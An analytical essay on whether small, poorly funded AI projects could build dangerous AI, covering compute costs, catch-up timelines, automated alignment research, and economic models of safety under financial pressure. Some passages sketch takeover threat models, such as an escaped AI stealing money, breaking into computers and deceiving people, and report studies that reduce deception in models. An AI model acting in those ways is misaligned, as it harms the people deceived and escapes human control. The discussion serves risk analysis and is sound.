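Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most thorough criticism in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a worse version of any new method to come before the complete one. That early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain and still be worth running on a very large cluster, and developers could combine it with language models. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more hardware will have a system that automates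 large parts of AI research.

Greenblatt also argues that a system with a simple core can still take a lot of work to develop. He writes that modern language models have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years to develop. Hanson made much the same argument in 1998. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

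Byrnes replied that adding imitation to a brain-like system would probably hold it back, since an imitator repeats a puzzling statement instead of asking what it means, as a person would. He added that a weak version that did only what language models can do would attract little attention and fall outside his claim about the last 30 person-years. He compared language models to the Go programs that AlphaGo overtook. Greenblatt answered that, on this analogy, language models would be doing a substantial share of human work before the new method beat them, and the new method would win by using vast computing resources, which doesn't sound much like a small team in a basement.

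Greenblatt has the stronger argument on hardware. Byrnes's own figure for one card assumes years of refinement, and a company with 100,000 chips can use a method long before it is efficient. But the company can only do this if it knows about the method. Byrnes pointed out in the 2023 essay that people run far more experiments on small machines than on giant clusters. A startup or university group that found a much better algorithm might get it working on whatever hardware it had.

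Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's method may combine, say, 20 separate innovations. The commenter thought a team that had found half of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person. Someone else replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

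Greenblatt put the chance of something close to the basement scenario at about 3%. In his version, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years for that change, so the 3% does not cover every case he has in mind. Even so, 3% is high for an event that could be catastrophic if safeguards and containment also failed.

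### What follows for small projects

In Byrnes's scenario, a shortage of money hardly reduces what a team can build, so a project that loses its funding becomes less careful but not much less capable. The team would still have to pay its researchers or find volunteers. Cheap research also has a safety advantage. Byrnes expects little pressure to earn revenue quickly, because the team would not need investors to pay for ever more compute. A hobbyist with a day job could take the time to stop and test. But funders would have little power to restrain someone who barely needed them.

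Byrnes expects very little warning. Until shortly before superintelligence, he thinks the method would look like one more niche of AI research, with some enthusiasts and perhaps a few commercial uses. A single training run might then take it to superintelligence, possibly within the same week. The developers might still be exploring what they had built at that point. Tests could also mislead them, because an AI that keeps learning may fail at a task when tested and work it out later.

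Byrnes therefore wants alignment methods and procedures for testing an AI in isolation to be ready before the new method looks relevant. That would be hard for five people with four months of funding left and a program that does nothing impressive yet. A team with a long lead and a secret algorithm could deliberately slow down and use its lead for testing, but he thinks this would gain months at best. A team close to bankruptcy would struggle to fund even that delay.

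AGI that could be built on one graphics card would be hard to regulate. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch, so knowing what runs in the giant data centres would help governments only slightly. He considers rules against experimenting with toy models and publishing the results too unlikely to be worth discussing. One commenter feared that limits on compute would backfire by forcing AI companies to look for more efficient methods. Scarcity would then make AI cheaper and therefore more dangerous, but the commenter offered no evidence for this.

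It is less clear whether the rest of the world could contain such a system. A commenter argued that an AI would depend for a long time on power stations, chip factories and supply chains run by people, which would give people time to respond. Byrnes answered that it could steal money, break into computers, and hire people or deceive them into helping. He thought that if humanity were gone, it could keep running with solar panels, salvaged chips and a few robots. Neither could point to much evidence, but the disagreement matters because a small team would probably have no containment plan of its own.

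### Researchers who present their work as safer

Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms of safety, favouring the words "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and "interpretability". He believes they are generally sincere but mistaken, and that they will convince friends, colleagues and regulators as they have convinced themselves. Public campaigns against language models make this easier, because these researchers can agree that language models are dangerous and offer their own work as the alternative. A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, replied that the group objects to growing capabilities whatever the method.

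Byrnes supports this claim with a handful of examples rather than a survey, and he judges the researchers by a premise that many of them would dispute. A system whose workings people can inspect might be safer than a language model of equal ability. Byrnes objects that a more powerful method brings AGI closer before anyone knows how to align it, whatever the researchers intend. Some of the small projects in the 2020 survey, such as Susaro, also advertised their safety. A team that cannot match language models on performance has few other selling points for funders, so it has a financial reason to believe its approach is safer.

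## What individuals and small budgets achieve with current AI methods

Byrnes's claim that one graphics card could be enough for AGI depends on a method nobody has found yet. With current methods, a small budget can be enough to invent a useful new technique, and a gaming computer can run a good model that somebody else trained. But training a model as good as the best ones costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

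### Inventing new techniques

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the techniques behind modern language models. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the FLOP in its experiments and work out the speed of the hardware.

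He then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The result is much the same if the limit is the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Eight H100s rent for roughly $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a full year.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, falls well within both limits. Its inventors at Google ran the experiments for their 2017 paper on one machine with eight GPUs, and Barnett puts the total computation at 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At full speed, one RTX 4090 gaming card could do that much computation in less than six days. Some other innovations need a lot of hardware but little computation. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of FLOP, but its developers tested it on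 hardware about six times as fast as eight H100s.

Barnett counted only published experiments. Failed attempts may have used far more compute, although a team with a tight budget might have wasted less. He also left out the earlier research behind each innovation and the later tests at larger scale, which are needed because a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. His finding is also only about hardware. A hobbyist with the eight GPUs used for the transformer would still have needed the idea, and its inventors also had salaries and expert colleagues.

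New techniques are also becoming more expensive to develop. Excluding those that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop each technique grew about 2.5 times a year, while the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3 times a year. If this continues, developing a typical new technique in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $26 million a year to rent.

Barnett thinks strict limits on compute could instead lead researchers towards techniques that take less compute to develop and work better on small systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly suggests that a long-term limit might produce algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, and adds that academic laboratories already do this to some extent. This gives some support to the commenter on Byrnes's essay who feared that scarcity would make AI cheaper,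 but the idea is still a conjecture, and nobody has measured the effect.

### What one person can do

On a narrow task, a single researcher can build a model that beats others thousands of times larger. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. It starts with a set of working notes and a rough guess at the whole answer to a puzzle. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. A language model, by contrast, writes its answer piece by piece, so one wrong piece can ruin the whole answer.

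Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the network on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, scored 4.9%. The network also solved 87% of a set of very hard sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples. Training a network this small takes a few days on a handful of data-centre GPUs, at a cost many hobbyists could afford. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists the work as the winner of the first prize for papers.

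The network learns one type of puzzle from examples of that type. It is not generally intelligent, and it cannot write a sentence or plan a day. Large models have since passed its ARC scores by a wide margin. Someone who agrees with Byrnes could still take its results as a hint that much more efficient learning is possible, though solving puzzles with a single correct answer is very different from running a company. Jolicoeur-Martineau works at a Samsung laboratory in Montréal, so the project was small but not independent.

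Andrej Karpathy is closer to a lone developer, although an unusually well-connected one. He was a founding employee of OpenAI and now works independently. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent runs the experiments. The agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks the result. It keeps the change if the model has improved, discards it if not, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). VentureBeat reports that in one night the agent finished 126 experiments and cut the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 3%.

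Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that, in a longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, training became 11% faster. Two days on one data-centre GPU costs around $150, plus the agent's fees. A student might need months to do the same work by hand.

Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different and much weaker model, not improving itself. That model's training code was only 630 lines long. Frontier companies' code is vastly longer, although Karpathy thinks extending the method to it is "just engineering". Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from its previous experiments.

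A more serious limitation is that the method needs a quick, reliable score. An agent can test in five minutes whether a change makes a small model better at predicting text, but there is no similarly quick test for general intelligence. Researchers have since built agents that tune other stages of training or search for ways to attack AI systems. However, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that this research mostly measures progress on a single problem, so it doesn't show whether the agents apply what they learn on one problem to the next.

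The individual also depends on whoever trained the agent's language model. Karpathy's experiments were cheap because a company had already paid to train that model, which is expensive.

### Training a model to match the frontier

A shortage of money matters most for training a competitive model from scratch, but any fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips improve and better algorithms need less compute for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to identify what is in a photograph, with 93% accuracy on a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

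Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives everyone, including the richest developers, a better model for the same money. Small teams therefore get what the leaders had a few years earlier, but by then the leaders have better models. Dangerous capabilities would usually appear first in the models of the largest investors and later in everyone else's.

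The delay gives the rest of the world time to prepare. A large developer could use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this approach may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. It also fails if the large developer releases the stronger model's weights.

If a small AGI project uses ordinary methods, then, its system will probably arrive in the world Christiano expects, where stronger ones already exist.

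### Whether the gap closes

The leaders' advantage may also shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier company that also starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times more each year. They used a published formula for the loss of a well-trained model:

L = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

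Here C is the training compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction takes far more compute than the last.

Both developers benefit from better algorithms, which are assumed to make compute go 2.8 times further each year, and from better chips, which add a factor of 1.4. The effective compute that $1,000 buys therefore grows 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.9 times a year. The frontier company's effective compute grows 3.9 × 3.6, or about 14, times a year. If $1,000 buys 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP at the start, the formula gives a gap in loss that peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The gap shrinks because the frontier company, though still improving, has little room left to improve.

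In the same calculation, the frontier company is spending about $340 million by year ten to stay 0.09 ahead of somebody who spends $1,000. By year twenty it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Its spending would have to stop growing at this rate long before then, which would close the gap sooner.

The timing of the widest gap depends on the formula, and an older version with a smaller exponent puts it about ten years after the start. Real-world data are also limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models that are cheap to run, the gap with the best models on a test of academic knowledge had narrowed markedly. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They also assume that all developers train on the same kind of human text. Companies now train models on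 text written by other models, and by trial and error on tasks such as programming. The researchers are unsure whether their argument holds for these methods.

A small difference in loss can hide a large difference in what a model can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows that whether a poorer developer catches up depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, as a test scored out of 100% does, the poorer developer eventually catches up because both approach the same ceiling. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That quantity grows extremely slowly, from 3.8 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to 4.5 at 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

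The length of task that an AI system can finish is a measure with no upper limit. If one system makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%, they score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps. But when one mistake ruins a task, the first system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has the same chance at about 690. Skill at games is similar, since one program can keep getting stronger than another indefinitely. However, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program.

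The safety risk from small developers depends on what kind of capability a harm requires. Fogelson and colleagues argue that some harms depend mostly on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Small developers would eventually cross it too, however far ahead the frontier had moved. Other harms depend on being better than an opponent, as when an attacker has to get past defences that other AI systems keep improving, and a small project would stay behind in these cases.

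They apply the same reasoning to alignment. If many groups have roughly frontier-level systems and one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the outcome depends on the least aligned system. If well-aligned systems can defend against misaligned ones, the average level of alignment matters more, and having many well-aligned systems may even help. Byrnes and Christiano have the same disagreement about containment.

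### How many years behind

A simple formula gives the time a small team needs to catch up with today's frontier. Let C be what a model costs to train now, B the team's budget and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C divided by g<sup>t</sup>. The team can afford it when that equals B, so

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that costs $500 million and a team with $50,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.21. If costs fall threefold each year, the wait is 9.21 / 1.10 = 8.4 years. If they fall tenfold, it is 9.21 / 2.30 = 4 years.

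The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, and the figure of 2.8 in *Meek Models* comes from the same research. The formula uses dollars, so g must also account for chips getting cheaper by a factor of 1.4 each year. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.4 gives a g of about 3.9 for training costs, and the wait is then 6.7 years.

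OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By March 2026, hobbyists could train a model that did as well on a standard set of tests for less than $50, using eight H100s for two hours. By this rough comparison, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.6 per year.

A team can match an existing model faster than the first team built it, because it knows the result is possible and can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. In informal estimates that include these advantages, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 16 or more each year, but the estimates vary enormously depending on which models are compared.

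Evidence also suggests that small budgets gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which earlier research had put at a factor of 22,000. They trained small models, removed one modern technique at a time and measured how much extra compute the older version needed. Most techniques saved less than half the compute, and the combined gain from all those tested was less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other papers that untested techniques contributed a further factor of less than 10, which puts the total gain at small scale below a factor of 100.

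Most of the missing factor came from techniques that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers extended the trend to 2023 training runs and attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and amount of data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped small developers.

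This contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that scale had a negligible effect on such gains. The newer study has the advantage of controlled experiments, but its largest model had only 29 million weights, so its figures for large models are extrapolated from far smaller ones.

A gain of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. Combined with cheaper chips, it makes g about 2.1:

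| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Assumption | Years from $500 million to $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Cheaper chips, with the slow algorithmic progress seen at small scale | 12.2 |
| 3 | The usual estimate of algorithmic progress alone | 8.4 |
| 3.9 | The usual estimate, with cheaper chips | 6.7 |
| 10 | Much faster progress, for example by learning from stronger models | 4.0 |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because $50,000 buys far more compute than these experiments used. Six to ten years seems reasonable for a team that trains from scratch and does not copy a stronger model. The formula also leaves out salaries and data, and it assumes the leaders' methods become public. If frontier companies keep their best techniques secret, small teams will wait longer.

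In the formula, losing 90% of the budget multiplies C/B by 10, which adds ln(10)/ln(g) to the wait. At g = 3.9, that is only 1.7 years. A funding collapse therefore delays when a team can train a given model but does not rule it out, and the rest of the world gets that much longer to prepare. Laws that exempt developers below a fixed compute threshold also have a problem, because the same amount of compute yields more capability every year.

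A small team that trains a 2026-level model for $50,000 in 2033 will be behind the frontier, but if that model could do serious harm in 2026, it may still be able to in 2033.

### Running other people's models

A team willing to use somebody else's model doesn't have to wait nearly as long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The most powerful card in the comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500.

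A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, some of which has to hold the text the model is working on. If a user compresses each weight to about half a byte, the rest of the memory can hold a model with around 40 billion weights. EXAONE 4.0, which LG released in July 2025, has 32 billion weights. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model, had scored 75% in December 2024.

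The lag ranged from about six months on an index that combines several tests to just over twelve months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. It was a little over seven months on GPQA-Diamond and on a broader test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Long tasks are also harder for a gaming card, because the text the model is working with takes up more of the card's memory.

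These figures come from models released up to August 2025. If the lag has stayed the same, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run the equivalent of a frontier model released between December 2025 and June 2026. But the agents that Karpathy and others use do much more than answer exam questions, and the gap on long tasks may differ from the 6 to 12 months measured on tests. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a reason to expect a larger gap, because small differences in error rates add up over many steps.

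A team without a gaming card can pay to use a model over the internet, and this is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on several tests between April 2024 and late 2025. For a fixed score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. The rate varied widely, and on GPQA-Diamond the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

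A shortage of money does little to limit a small project's ability to run models, and the project can keep a fairly recent model even after its funding ends. Its additions to the model may be modest, but they could still matter, for example if the project set the model to work without supervision.

### Whether AI agents make safety work cheaper

Agents that can improve a training program might also be able to make a model safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

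For each failure, one group of agents surveyed existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and spent about 30 minutes training the model on a single H200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. A separate program scored the result on tests whose questions the agents never saw. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

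The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents did not know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. But the agents could see their results and try again, which the humans could not do. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

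An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees, whereas the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 plus GPU rental, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the less routine problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This is a stand-in for people trying to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours. According to Anthropic, the strong model achieved 97% of the improvement it would have gained from training on correct answers. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which is higher than the $4 partly because it includes the cost of training the models.

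Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers' time holds back alignment research, and a team of three has especially little of it. At these prices, a poor team can spend a few thousand dollars on work that would once have needed a safety specialist. A hobbyist could probably afford to make an open-weight model less deceptive before releasing it.

The agents need a good test for the failure in question. When they tried to improve on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other situations, so somebody still has to choose or build several benchmarks. That is feasible for a language model with a well-known fault, but it would be much harder for a new kind of system like the one Byrnes imagines, for which nobody has written the tests. Chen and colleagues chose problems that a benchmark can score, partly because automated researchers are more dangerous where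 people cannot easily check their work.

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best models has stayed the same or risen, because newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. Running one programming benchmark on some models cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues say that independent and academic testers cannot afford such prices. A small project that works with small models avoids most of this expense, but its testing costs rise as its models become more capable.

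The same $4 an hour also buys capability research, and the half-hour of training that makes a small model more honest could make it less honest with different data. A team with four months of funding left and $1,000 to spend could hire agents to make its model less deceptive or more capable, and the capability work is more likely to impress an investor.

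## How a shortage of money affects spending on safety

A team that spends its last $1,000 on making its model more impressive rather than safer may be making a choice that is sensible for itself but bad for everyone else. This is risk shifting, which means taking a gamble whose gains go to the decision-maker and whose losses fall largely on others. Economists usually apply the term to the owners of a nearly bankrupt company, who keep the gains if a risky bet succeeds and leave their creditors with the loss if it fails. When a company releases an unsafe AI system, the losses may fall on people who have never dealt with the company.

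### A gamble with other people's losses

A hypothetical company is running out of money and has a new model ready. Success would be worth 100 units to the founders. If they test the model carefully first, they have a 10% chance of finding money in time. If they release it now, that chance is 40%, but there is also a 5% chance that the model causes 1,000 units of harm to other people. In this simplified example, testing removes the danger and failure leaves the founders with nothing.

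| | Test first | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain to the founders | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.40 × 100 = 40 |
| Expected harm to others | 0 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Expected value to society | 10 | 40 − 50 = −10 |

The founders release because releasing is worth 40 to them and waiting is worth only 10. For society as a whole, releasing is worth −10 and waiting is worth 10, so waiting would be better. The founders can make this choice even if they know exactly how large the danger is and wish no one ill. They would wait if they gave other people's losses more than 60% of the weight they give their own gains.

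Skipping tests isn't always risk shifting. If the chance of harm were 2%, the expected harm would be 20. Releasing immediately would then be worth 20 to society, which is still better than waiting.

Liability, the obvious remedy, has the least effect on the companies with the most reason to gamble. If the founders expect to pay L when the model does harm, releasing is worth 40 − 0.05 × L to them, which falls below 10 once L exceeds 600. But a company nearly out of money cannot pay 600, and limited liability protects the founders' own savings. A court could take at most what the release earned, which is 100 if it succeeded, and that lowers the expected gain from 40 to 38.

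Compulsory insurance would make the company pay before the release. At a 5% chance of harm, cover for the full 1,000 would cost at least 50, more than the release is worth to the founders. If some quick testing cut that chance to 0.5%, the premium could fall to about 5. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the company's work, a point Rose (1990) makes about airline insurers in *Profitability and Product Quality*. However, it is hard for an insurer to estimate the chance of a kind of accident that has never happened.

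A longer runway can change the founders' choice without anyone having to estimate the harm from a release. Suppose a donor pays for six more months, which raises the chance of finding money after careful testing from 10% to 45%. Testing is now worth 45 to the founders and releasing is worth 40, so they test. If a smaller grant raised the chance only to 30%, they would still release.

### The race model

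The founders in this example have no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking, since cutting safety can raise c − s by at most 1.

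The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which none of them could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have been equally safe. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

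s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams or increasing enmity lowers the level of safety, s, and making skill matter more raises it.

Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

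| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, because they can better judge when cutting safety would benefit them. If every capability is public, the leader cuts safety just far enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to compete, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot, as in the last two rows, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

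In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true in 2026, when developers publish benchmark scores for almost every new model.

These results depend on the assumptions that only the first AI matters, that safety always slows a team down, and that a team can win only through skill or haste. The model also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, so it includes no risk shifting. Teams in the model cut safety because they dislike losing, even though they would suffer the consequences.

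The model has no term for money, but a loss of funding would presumably lower a team's capability. If five teams each know only their own capability, with μ = 2 and e = 1, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/5. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 32% chance of winning, so its chance of causing a disaster is about 22%. If it loses funding and its capability drops to 1, its safety level falls to 0.2, but its chance of winning falls to 6%, which reduces its chance of causing a disaster to about 5%. This is reassuring only if a team that doesn't win can do no harm, which is probably wrong for a system that could help someone make a weapon.

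### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Other industries have decades of data on money and accidents. Rose followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, with its accidents the next year. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. After Rose adjusted for differences in routes and experience and for the general improvement in safety over time, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the early 1980s accident rate, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

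The link between higher profits and fewer crashes was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This counts against the possibility that good management explains both.

Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. The same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents among small airlines, while large airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data were too imprecise to establish that the two groups differed, but reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986 showed the pattern much more clearly. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Under either explanation, a small AI project would be more like a small airline than a large one.

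A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and 7% less likely for every 10% by which performance differed from the target in either direction. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to meet the target. If the same holds for AI, a team that needs one more good result to secure an investment might be more dangerous than one that has already given up on raising money.

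Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt as a share of its assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day were 6.5% higher. Cohn and Wardlaw did not regard this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. The links they found between injuries and both cash and cash flow disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time.

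Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. In 2007 and 2008, credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more to spend on their other businesses. In each case, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison is the weakest, since it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies.

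New funding can come with pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more injuries and illnesses after companies break the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more control and lets them push for lower costs. A funder who rescues an AI project on strict terms might similarly push it to cut costs at the expense of safety.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from mining. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) matched three decades of injury records from American metal mines with the world prices of 16 metals. No single mine controls those prices, so changes in them work almost like an experiment. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, the mine earned more, but injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and inspectors found 0.13% more violations of safety rules.

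Charles and colleagues explain this by the cost of lost production. A high metal price gives a mine more cash for new equipment, but it also makes every hour of training or maintenance more expensive, because workers could have spent that hour digging. To separate the two effects, they looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. When the price of one mine's metal rises, the parent company has more cash to share with its other mines, but an hour's work at those mines is worth no more than before. A 1% rise of this kind reduced injuries at the other mines by 0.021%. This supports Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that a lack of cash makes workplaces more dangerous, but Charles and colleagues also found that in a boom, the incentive to keep producing outweighs the safety benefit of extra cash.

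Nearly all these effects are modest. If an AI team's safeguards became 20% more likely to fail, the overall danger would not rise if the team's chance of reaching a dangerous capability also fell by 17%, and a serious loss of funding could easily reduce it that much. However, the studies mostly measure the ordinary ups and downs of established businesses, not the last four months of a failing one. Airlines, factories and mines also have inspectors and minimum standards, while a small AI team may be free to stop its safety work entirely.

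### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

Injuries and minor accidents are common enough to count, but they may be a poor guide to catastrophes. In Rose's study of airlines, the average airline had 1.35 accidents a year and only 0.17 fatal ones. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal accidents because fatal ones were so rare, and argued that both probably have the same causes. When fatal accidents were analysed alone, the estimated effect of profits was larger but much less precise.

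The effect of a money shortage on safety is far harder to detect in AI. Suppose 100 projects each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a shortage of money raises that chance to 0.11%. On average, a disaster would then happen about every nine years instead of every ten, and nobody could detect the difference until several disasters had happened.

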